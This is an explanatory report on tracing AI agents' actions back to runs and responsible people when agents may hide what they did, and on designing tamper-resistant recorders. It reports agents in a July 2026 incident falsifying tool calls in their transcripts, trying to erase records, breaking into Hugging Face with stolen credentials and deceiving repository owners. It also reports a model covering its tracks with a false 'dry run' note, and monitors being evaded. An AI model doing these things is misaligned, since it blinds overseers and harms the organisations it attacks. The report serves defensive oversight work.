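# Attributing the Actions of AI Agents That Try to Hide Them

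## What attribution requires and how an agent can defeat it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Attribution means linking an agent's action, or something the agent left behind, to the run that produced it, to the model and settings in use, and to the person or organisation responsible. Investigators need it after an accident or an attack, and companies need it for routine questions, such as whether an employee or a program wrote a piece of code, or which of their agents opened an account.

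The underlying idea, provenance, is older than language models. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the objects, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. Agents complicate this because they often have enough access to change the records about themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents researching how to falsify or delete their own transcripts.

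### From artifact to responsible person

Attribution traces an artifact to the action that produced it, the agent run that took the action, the model and settings used in that run, and the person or organisation responsible for it. An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind, such as a file, a commit (a saved set of changes to a codebase), an account, a credential, a scheduled job or a message. The action is usually a tool call, which is an agent's request to run a command or use a service. A run is one continuous execution of an agent on one task. It is the smallest unit worth naming, and naming only the model is not enough because the same model may be executing thousands of other runs at the same time.

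| Link | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Artifact to action | A transcript with full tool calls and outputs; the outside service's own log; matching timestamps and identifiers |
| Action to run | A session identifier; a credential that only one run holds |
| Run to model and settings | The exact model and system version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, the surrounding code |
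| Model and settings to responsible party | A record of who started the task, who granted access, and who built or operates each component |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan describe much of this evidence in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which adapts accident-investigation methods from fields such as aviation. They ask developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model. They also want a record of whether the agent got into each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or by creating its own account. That record matters a great deal for attribution because an outside service may see only the account. An artifact can easily remain after the log that would explain it is gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and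 some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

A log entry can also be too incomplete to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that contains a database call but omits the query and the returned data. It also describes a longer version of the chain, from user to agent to skill (an add-on that extends an agent) to tool to service. If one agent delegates a task to another, and the second calls an outside service through a third-party skill, a log of the call alone identifies the immediate executor but no one upstream.

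The last link needs information from outside the run. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a dictionary that maps each party to the components it developed, deployed or maintains. Finding the party is then mostly a lookup. Finding how much that party contributed to a harm is much harder. Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of party *p* to harm ω as

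κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ is the sequence of events that took place and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Nobody observes the second term. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor, something that investigators can approximate by replaying a run or by removing components one at a time. Records can therefore establish who stood behind a run, while the share of blame remains a judgment.

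### One run, four artifacts

In a hypothetical case, Dana, an engineer at a small software firm, asks a coding agent to fix a slow test suite. The agent runs for eleven minutes. Afterwards, four artifacts exist: a commit that changes the tests, a scheduled job that clears a cache every night, a new access token for the firm's code-hosting service, and a note in a file that the agent loads at the start of later runs.

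With good records, each of these can be traced to Dana in a few steps. The transcript, the stored sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, contains the command that made the commit, and the commit identifier in the command's output matches the one in the repository. The transcript also contains a session identifier. The configuration stored under that identifier gives the model version and the instructions, and the task record lists Dana as the person who started the run and the firm as its operator. The code host's own log of token creation is a second source for the token.

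If the agent can edit the session log, the entry for the tool call that created the token may be missing, and then nothing in the log links the token to that action. The code host's log may still give a time and an account for the token, but no similar record exists for the note. Once Dana's colleagues learn that the agent could edit the session log, they also have no good reason to trust the remaining entries, including those about the harmless commit. This is why Nian and colleagues treat the integrity of evidence as foundational.

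Suppose instead that the session log is missing and the firm gives all its agents one shared credential. The code host's log shows that an account called deploy-bot created a token at 14:06. Five other runs and two engineers were using deploy-bot that afternoon. Investigators can be certain that the token was created, but they can't link the action to a run, so they can't link it to the settings or to Dana either.

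The commit might instead carry Dana's name, because the agent ran on her laptop and used her settings for Git, the program that stores the commits. The link from action to run then fails in a different way, because her colleagues attribute the commit to Dana and never look for a run. This is arguably worse than a gap, which would at least prompt a search. Dana started the task and may well be responsible for it, but she did not write the change and can't explain it.

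Something similar happened in a mathematics project, with no sign of intent to deceive. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how language models translated a proof into a computer-checkable form. Model sessions produced all 2,778 commits in the repository, but Git attributes 2,314 of them (83.3%) to human accounts. Only 788 commits (28.4%) carry any mark of an agent, either as the named account or as a listed co-author. This happened because early sessions ran in developers' own terminals and inherited the machine's default Git credentials.

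### Four ways to break the chain

An agent can undermine the link from artifact to action by deleting, rewriting or inventing entries in the record. If the same editable file holds the session identifier and the model version, the agent can also tamper with the links to the session and the model version.

An agent can use mimicry, making its activity look like that of a person or another agent. This can break the link from an action to the run that produced it, and therefore to the responsible person. Even a complete, unaltered log may then point to the wrong run or person. Deploy-bot and Dana's Git settings are accidental examples of the same problem.

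An agent can act where nothing records its actions. The recorder is the component that writes the log of an agent's actions, and its coverage is the share of those actions that it captures. If an action falls outside that coverage, investigators have no recorded action to connect its artifacts to. In Dana's case, a recorder that captures only tool calls would log the creation of the nightly job but not what the job does at three in the morning. Nian and colleagues note that a record alone is not enough to tell whether a step never happened or happened unrecorded, which they count as an open problem.

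Finally, the agent can hide content inside activity that the recorder captures faithfully. One method is steganography, which hides a message inside content that looks innocent. More broadly, a covert channel is any path that carries information although nobody designed or permitted it to. Suppose the note in Dana's repository reads as advice about caching, but a later run takes a hidden instruction from it. The records correctly tie the note to the first run and the later work to the later run, but they don't connect the two, which breaks the link from the later artifact to the action that explains it.

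That connection is hard to establish even when nobody hides anything. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, notes that a log can show that one agent sent a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

An agent can combine these methods, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. For example, a log that nobody can alter still doesn't show which user acted if eight users share the account it records.

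### Cooperative and adversarial provenance

Provenance is cooperative if its accuracy depends on each component reporting its own work honestly, and adversarial if it must stay accurate even though the component it describes may be trying to falsify it. Cooperative provenance is enough for ordinary software such as a compiler, which cannot decide to stamp a different version number on a file, but not for an agent that can use a command line to falsify the record.

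GitHub, the code-hosting company, provides a working example of the cooperative chain. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, commits from its cloud agent list the agent, Copilot, as author and the person who started the task as co-author. Each commit is signed and links to the session log. GitHub announced these links in March 2026 in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Users can delete local sessions, which run from their own machines, but can only archive cloud sessions. The strength of the chain therefore depends on where the agent ran, and an agent that works with its user's permissions may also be able to delete local sessions.

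Elsewhere the label often depends on the agent itself. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) observes that agents commonly commit through their ordinary command-line tool, often write the commit message themselves, and may or may not mention their involvement in it. Users can remove the label too. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution text with anything they like, and Cursor lets them turn it off. It also describes a proposed change to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files and had no agent label. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code, and the available evidence does not show who was right. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat labels as a lower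 bound on agent activity.

Wang and colleagues sort such evidence into three kinds. Instrumented records come from the software that runs the agent, inferred records come from a later judgment by a person or model, and declared records, which they rank weakest, are the agent's own reports. The agent's stated reasoning is a declared record, however carefully it is stored, because it is text the model produced rather than an observation of the computation behind its actions, and it may cite a document that the model never used.

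Instrumented records are better, but only if they survive. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or similar protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable but does not necessarily prevent them. Their collection is curated and relies heavily on preprints in this area, so it does not rule out the existence of protected systems. Nian and colleagues reviewed a different set of work and found two approaches with protected records. One candidate, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a tamper-evident ledger for fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. Such a ledger would help link a run to its model, but would be much less useful for linking an artifact to a tool call.

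When security engineers can't trust a party's self-reports, they usually put the checking somewhere that party has no control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach by treating the model as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as the kernel, the privileged core that mediates every request. Current products fall short of this. All four agents in the paper's case study enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input.

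### Error, shortcut or concealment

An agent can break the chain of evidence without meaning to. An agent that fills a disk and then deletes old logs to make room has made an error. One that turns off detailed logging to make tests run faster has taken a shortcut, and the lost record is a side effect. Concealment means changing the record to keep someone from finding out what happened.

The word "deliberate" needs care when applied to a language model. Ezell and colleagues classify agents' errors by observable flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out, and explicitly avoid assuming a human-like mental state. Deliberate concealment can likewise mean only that the agent's alterations correspond to what a reviewer would object to, with no claim about what happens inside the model.

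Even so, the categories overlap in practice. Many of the OpenAI agents that METR studied had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and they were trying to get a passing score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; their main target was an automated scorer. Their behaviour therefore looks more like cheating on a test than plotting against the operators. This difference matters less for attribution than it might seem, because a transcript altered to fool a scorer will also mislead a person who reads it later.

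This is why a defender may have to plan for concealment without being able to prove it. The best evidence of intent would be the agent's reasoning, but that is a declared record and, as Ezell and colleagues note, not always faithful to what drove the action. A transcript the agent could edit is also poor evidence of whether it did. The defender also has to decide what to record before the run, when there is no behaviour to judge, and Nian and colleagues point out that recovery after the fact cannot add fields that nobody captured.

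Most failures are probably mundane, and treating every agent as an adversary takes money and storage and reduces privacy. That seems a good reason to match the effort to what an agent can do. An agent that can create credentials and schedule jobs deserves more suspicion than one that drafts text. But many measures against adversarial agents also catch honest mistakes. Separate identities for the agents, which the mathematics project set up only in its later stages, would have prevented the false authorship from the start.

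### Why a short run can matter for a long time

Dana's agent ran for eleven minutes, but its artifacts stayed active after it stopped. The token works until it expires or somebody revokes it, and the job runs every night.

Pirch and colleagues describe how a popular family of open-source agents works on users' own machines. The software waits for an event, such as a message from a person or a scheduled trigger. It then loads the relevant memory and session history, builds the prompt from them, and lets the model act. A scheduled job can therefore start a run that no person asked for, and a note from an earlier run can become part of the instructions for a later one. METR reports a similar handover in a real incident, in which one agent passed a dossier of its work to a later agent with the same task, and the later agent built on it.

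An investigator may therefore have the complete record of a single run and still be unable to explain the run. The investigator also has to trace the note or job back to whatever created it, which current tools do poorly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that provenance work in this area consists mostly of static logging. Undoing a bad entry requires lineage, a record of the later material derived from that entry. If another run uses Dana's token three weeks later, her firm needs to know which run created the token and which runs have held it since.

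## What agents have been seen to do to their own records

The best evidence of agents tampering with records of their own work comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, focusing mainly on 7 to 13 July.

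### The attack on Hugging Face

From the evening of 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, and these were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

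OpenAI meant the agents to run in isolation, but on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board that others could read. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and by early on 12 July they had reached private repositories and database records. A large share of the agents then stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

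About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour is therefore mainly that of a model no customer has used, and many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

The agents targeted the transcripts because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read each transcript to check how the agent got its flag. OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted those flags for a perfect score. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face hoped to find out there how the check worked.

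### False entries in real transcripts

The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scoring. At least 96 transcripts (a little over 7%) contain falsified tool calls, in which the transcript shows something other than what happened. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows a different word returned at once, because the command never ran.

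The agents quickly got better at this. By the end of 9 July at least 30 runs had tampered with tool calls, but the method the agents were sharing could only add false text before the real output. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to suppress the real output, and later that morning two agents separately found ways to make the transcript show one command while another ran. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra count at least a dozen agents that helped develop these methods and nearly a hundred that repeated the results. The agent that coordinated much of the board's work devoted more than 15% of its assignments to manipulating transcripts. A failed attempt could leave a run unable to use any tools, and several agents seem to have ended their own runs this way.

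A false entry of this kind breaks the link from artifact to action as soon as it is written. Protecting the log afterwards does not restore the link, because it only preserves the false entry.

The method had two limits that matter to a defender. An agent had to take preparatory steps, which appear in its transcript, and it could not see any output that the transcript did not contain. A reader who noticed the preparation would know to distrust everything after it, but would not know what had really run. All the falsified calls that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators also looked for subtler ones, and for runs that used many false calls towards a larger goal, and found neither.

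The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed several cases the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that founded the message board. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

### Attempts to rewrite the past

Once an agent had seen its calculated flag, falsifying the next tool call could not help, because the earlier entry would still be there. The agents called this being "poisoned", and poisoned agents wanted to change or delete old entries.

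Agents commonly edited the log files they could reach. These edits did not change the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. The agents usually guessed this. One reasoned that an outside scorer probably still saw the raw record, but considered deleting the files anyway because "perhaps deletion helps".

Some agents tried to erase their records indirectly. They spent days trying to reset their containers (the isolated environments they work in), because a reset also deleted the most recent part of the transcript. The investigators found no evidence that an agent had deliberately caused a reset, though they found weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' experiments with tool calls had led to some resets. A successful attempt would have removed its own traces from the transcript, so the investigators' confidence rests mainly on the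 message board, where agents reported repeated failures. OpenAI has since reported that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July, and the investigators could not rule out that some agent rewrote its records then.

### Whom the agents meant to fool

In the cases the investigators saw, agents that gave a reason for altering a transcript named only the automated scorer as their target. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually just so they could take their next step. They very rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

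The clearest cases of agents misleading people involved the organisations under attack. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another chose one stolen credential over others because the account looked more established, which made its request for a dataset more likely to succeed. In at least one case, an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner from a compromised system, but it asked the board for consent first and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the attack, but none that did.

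One interpretation is that the agents had little intent to deceive humans. Besides their stated motives, the main evidence for this is that they left their reasoning readable. A dedicated search found no agent planning to doctor its reasoning to fool the scorer, even though anyone with the full transcript could have read the whole scheme there. An agent plotting against its operators would presumably have doctored its reasoning first.

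The readable reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, though. One agent doubted that its thoughts were logged, and the investigators suggest that agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their thoughts. If so, the agents were open where they expected no reader. They also had hardly anyone to deceive in these runs. One agent that found evidence of the breach wondered about notifying someone and noted that it had no user. We can't learn much from such runs about agents that regularly report to a manager.

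Because there were so many transcripts, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents they were studying. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and its account of the malicious repository change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

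An agent's written reasoning can also leave out its concealment. Anthropic reported an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks). In a small number of training episodes, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was working out how a grader would score it, but its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one case, the unwritten reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. This is a different company's model, but the example shows that when an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention concealment, that is weak evidence that the agent hid nothing.

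The other reading is that the motive hardly matters, because an agent that did want to deceive people could use the same skills. This is right in an important respect. The agents imagined a scorer who read transcripts looking for misconduct, which is also what a human reviewer does. If a person graded the task, the agents would direct the same effort at that person.

Still, the agents' skills were incomplete, and none is known to have convinced anyone of a false story. A large group needed several days to develop the method, and the agents discussed it at length on a board that OpenAI could copy. To deceive an investigator, an agent would also have had to hide its preparation and planning, which these agents did not seriously try to do. The first reading therefore seems to describe these particular runs fairly well, but designing a recording system around it would be a mistake.

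### METR's judgement from May

METR had published a broader assessment, its first Frontier Risk Report, about two months before the incident. The report covers February and March 2026 and draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found agents much weaker at stealth and at modelling an adversary than at engineering. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

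A company actively investigates only once it suspects something. Until then, it relies on routine monitoring, which METR found to be of variable quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR doubts that current models could do the same. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and a model has to do that kind of thinking in reasoning that a monitor can read.

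METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (June 2026), compiled for the same report, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Twenty-five involve both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond the intended scope. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or to erase evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the companies had applied it.

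Some agents have tried to hide what they did. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in a few rare instances during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then covered their tracks. METR's scale for deception includes erasing evidence, but by June METR had not seen an agent do this well enough to defeat a routine check.

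The July agents seem to have gone further, since they put false outputs into the real transcripts and in some cases suppressed the true ones. They still fell short of METR's standard, because the preparation remained visible and the results were easy to spot. But the change was in the direction METR predicted, and it came quickly.

The list is a poor guide to which agents conceal the most. METR drew 18 of the 44 cases from its own evaluations, keeping only the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's models may make up most of the public cases simply because Anthropic publishes more of them. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

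### Rates and their denominators

System cards give rates, which seem more informative than a list of cases. Anthropic's are the most detailed of those considered here. The figures for Mythos Preview come from monitoring its use inside the company and reviewing its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one later model, gives similar figures from internal use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides an outside comparison from two collections of coding-agent sessions, SWE-chat and Transluce.

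| Behaviour | Rate | Counted over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering tracks after a rule violation (earlier versions of Mythos Preview) | under 0.001% | interactions in internal testing | *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour (earlier versions of Mythos Preview) | under 0.0002% | completions in internal use | Anthropic |
| Attempts to get around restrictions (Mythos Preview) | under 0.01% | completions in internal use | Anthropic |
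| Attempts to get around network restrictions (Mythos Preview) | about 0.05% | training episodes | Anthropic |
| Working around safety classifiers or permission checks (Mythos 5.1) | under 0.01% | monitored completions | Anthropic |
| Severe monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 1.9% | 4,990 sessions | *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* |
| Severe monitor evasion, Transluce | 0.0% | 3,671 transcripts | *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* |
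| Falsified tool calls, July incident | about 7% | about 1,300 transcripts | Greenblatt |

Only some of these rows describe concealment in a strict sense. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions were never subtle. Its dishonest behaviours come closer to concealment. An earlier version, which had been told to take only read-only actions, attached a note to a command saying it was a dry run, when the command would have posted a comment. After the system denied the command, the model claimed it had been an accident. Anyone who relied on the note in the log would have wrongly concluded that the command was not meant to post anything.

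The units are easy to misread. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds. If each completion has probability *p* of containing some behaviour, and cases occur independently, the share of runs with at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of completions in a run. With *p* at 0.01% and 200 completions, that is about 2% of runs. So a rate of one in ten thousand completions and a rate of one in fifty runs can describe the same agent. In practice cases probably cluster, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways around it, and the share of runs is then lower. Anthropic's figures are also upper limits, so the true rates could be well below them.

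The sample matters at least as much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, which is broader than tampering with logs. By this definition, it reports severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 95 cases, and in 0.0% of the Transluce transcripts after rounding, or one case at most. Chance does not explain a gap that large, so the two collections must differ in their tasks, models or users, or in how much of the behaviour a judge can see.

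The 7% from July comes from an even more selective sample. The investigators looked almost entirely at agents that had found the message board, many of which were already trying to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, and the investigators did not search the rest. If none of the rest falsified anything, the overall rate was under 1%.

A low rate in testing may also not hold in real work. Anthropic ran a 24-hour series of alignment tests before letting staff use Mythos Preview in agentic tools. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, partly because many of them are rare and the tests included too few long runs. Anthropic found these behaviours only later, in monitored internal use.

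Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that its monitoring found no instance of long-horizon deception or evasion of oversight. It also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It is also a reason to read the first finding cautiously, since monitors are more likely to miss misbehavior by a model that is better at evading them.

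### The cases nobody can count

Suppose agents conceal something *n* times and each case has probability *d* of being discovered. The expected number of known cases is then *nd*. Observers need *d* to estimate *n* from the known cases, but they rarely have a good estimate of it. Five known cases suggest about six in total if *d* is 0.9, and a hundred if *d* is 0.05. If agents get better at hiding, *d* falls, and the number of known cases can fall even while the total rises.

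A single multiplier would not correct the incident counts, because *d* varies from case to case. It is high for clumsy attempts and zero for attempts that succeed completely, so the counts never include completely successful concealment. All known attempts were crude, but we would see the same thing whether every agent is crude or only the crude ones get caught.

The July investigation shows how easily a count can wrongly come out at zero. The investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, though they later described these tests as obvious to spot. They learned of them only on their third visit to OpenAI, after submitting several drafts of their findings.

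Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra give a reason to doubt that better tampering went unseen. They think there is a large gap between the small tests they found and tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If some agents had crossed that gap, others should have got partway, and their partial successes should be visible. This argument is convincing for a group of 1,200 agents that shared methods openly and improved them in small steps, but much less so for a single agent that keeps its methods to itself or a new model that starts out more capable. The investigators also saw no messages on the board announcing a complete success, although they did not search for them thoroughly.

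Cotra was more pessimistic about the future two days after the findings came out. Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, a public collection of AI incidents, summarises her view that these agents were not trying hard to be sneaky and that a later collective could cover its tracks. She was unsure whether another warning this clear would come before it was too late. She had read the evidence closely, but this is a forecast, and the July transcripts cannot confirm or refute it.

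There is the least evidence for the days when the agents had the most access. OpenAI stated that by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the system that hosted the message board, which probably let them delete or edit messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from the agents that gained that access.

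## Recording every action from outside the agent's reach

An operator can avoid the kind of doubt that exists about the message board's last days by having something other than the agent write the record and storing it where the agent has no access. The operator must decide which events to record, where to put the recorder, who may write or delete entries, and how long to keep them.

### Which events to record

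Investigators usually start from a bad outcome and work backwards, so they need to know what the agent received as well as what it did. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally bases its advice on the customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. A log of the replies alone would show the unhelpful advice but not the reason for it, which is obvious if the log also includes the failed lookups.

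The log should also include actions that the system blocks. Anthropic could describe Mythos Preview's false "dry run" note only because its records included a blocked command.

Recording an agent's inputs matters most in cases of prompt injection, where the agent treats text in a web page or an email as an instruction. Suppose an agent reads a malicious page and then sends private data to a stranger. If the log includes the agent's message but not the page, investigators will probably blame the agent or its user.

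*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a log format that covers most of this. Operational entries record what the agent executed and the result, contextual entries record the data it exchanged with outside resources, and cognitive entries record its reasoning and plans. Zhang and colleagues note that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent.

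Each log entry also needs enough detail to be understood later. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used records a browser click as the number of an element on the page, without the text of the button or link. Their filter for risky actions skipped the decisive click in two harmful runs because the number didn't identify what the agent had clicked. Someone reading the log a month later would have the same problem, and the page might have changed by then. Recording only the name of a skill also leaves out too much detail. Pirch and colleagues point out that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

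For Dana's eleven-minute run, a good log would therefore contain the task as she typed it, the files and pages the agent read, and every tool call with its full arguments and output, including the calls that failed. It would also list the programs those calls started, the connections those programs opened, and each new credential or scheduled job. The log should also record each time the nightly job starts and which run created the job. These entries are easy to forget because they come after the run has ended.

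### Anderson's conditions, applied to a log

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out a standard for components that a hostile program must not be able to bypass. It describes a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. The checking mechanism must run on every attempt, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

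Anderson was designing access control, which decides whether to allow an action. The same conditions fit a recorder well, though it only has to note the action. A recorder's failure is arguably harder to spot, because a log that is missing an action looks normal, while somebody may notice the damage from a failed access check.

For a log, "always invoked" means that every action the agent takes must pass through the recorder. If an agent can send email through a recorded tool and also through an ordinary, unrecorded command, the recorder fails this condition even if it logs every use of the tool. The condition also covers any helper agents that the agent starts and any jobs it leaves behind.

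The recorder's code, stored entries and settings must all be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can't change old entries can still do a lot of harm if it can change the list of things to record.

The recorder needs to be small, which is a reason not to have it interpret what it records. A component that only copies each request into storage with a time and a run identifier is simple enough to check line by line, but one that also interprets file formats and has a language model write summaries is too complex for that. Operators who want summaries can produce them with a separate program that reads a copy of the log.

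In the July incident, the agents' edits to local log files left OpenAI's transcripts unchanged, but the recorder still stored false tool calls, apparently because it took its input from an environment that the agents had learned to manipulate. A recorder therefore needs to observe each action directly or, better still, carry it out. Anderson's design meets this requirement because the program can reach the data only through the mechanism.

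### Where the recorder can sit

| Position | Captures | Misses | What investigators must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | Messages, tool calls, outputs, any visible reasoning | What a command does after it starts; jobs that run later | The agent's own program and the account that runs it |
| Tool gateway | Each request to a tool, the credential used, the reply | Reasoning; effects inside the machine; tools the agent can reach directly | The gateway, and the absence of another route |
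| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made, including by scheduled jobs | The purpose of an action; what happens inside outside services | The system's core, and the limits on the agent's permissions |
| Hypervisor | Disk, memory and network activity of a whole virtual machine | Most of the meaning of that activity | The hypervisor and its administrators |
| Network edge | Destination, time and volume of traffic, and its content if the edge decrypts it | Everything local; traffic that leaves by another route | That all traffic passes the edge |

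Recording inside the agent's program takes almost no extra work. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the program keeps a list of messages, adds each output of the model to it, executes any tool call in that output, and adds the result. Saving the list gives a transcript, which is the only one of these records likely to explain why the agent did something. But the agents they study can install add-ons from strangers and modify their own code, so a recorder in the same program is within the agent's reach. Telling the agent not to touch the log does not change this, because only the model applies such instructions, and text that it reads later can override them.

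A tool gateway is a separate service that receives the agent's requests and makes the calls on its behalf. It is most useful when it also holds the credentials, because the agent then can't call the outside service on its own, and every call has to go through the gateway and be recorded. Its main weakness is the general-purpose command line. If the agent asks to run a script, the gateway logs one request, but the script may then do a hundred things that the gateway doesn't log. The gateway also doesn't log what a scheduled job like Dana's does later.

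The operating system can record what both the script and the job do, but it identifies activity by user account and process, not by agent run. To make entries traceable to a run, an operator should start each run in its own container or under its own account. The log's safety also depends on limiting the agent's permissions, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to switch logging off.

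A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, avoids this problem because even an administrator inside a virtual machine normally has no access to it. However, a recorder in the hypervisor captures disk blocks and memory contents, so investigators have to work out which files and programs were involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists virtual machines among the barriers the company has put around research agents since July. It presents them as a form of isolation, but the hypervisor that runs them is also a natural place for a recorder.

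Some products wrap an existing agent in a separate, secured runtime, so an operator can add a recorder without rewriting the agent. But a wrapper does not guarantee separation. Nvidia's NemoClaw, one of these products, had the weak file-access control that Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents they tested.

Traffic records from the network edge are useful mainly for determining whether data left the network. Most traffic is encrypted, so without decryption these records can show that an agent sent 40 megabytes to a storage service at 14:20, but not what the data contained. They also miss whatever an outside service then does at the agent's request, because that traffic starts elsewhere.

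For most companies, the best combination is probably a gateway that holds the credentials and an operating-system log outside the agent's permissions, with the transcript kept to help explain both. The gateway records what the agent requested, and the log records what ran. A false tool call like the one in July should show up as a command in the transcript with no matching process in the log.

### Who can write, delete and switch off

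Zhang and colleagues store their logs in an isolated environment that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. The agents' environment can send events to the log, but the agents cannot read it. This design is sensible, but the experiments don't show that it prevents tampering, because the researchers assume that attackers cannot tamper with the log.

Agents are barred from reading the log partly because reading it would show them what the recorder captures. Logs also tend to fill up with passwords and tokens, and a run that finds another run's token can act in that run's name.

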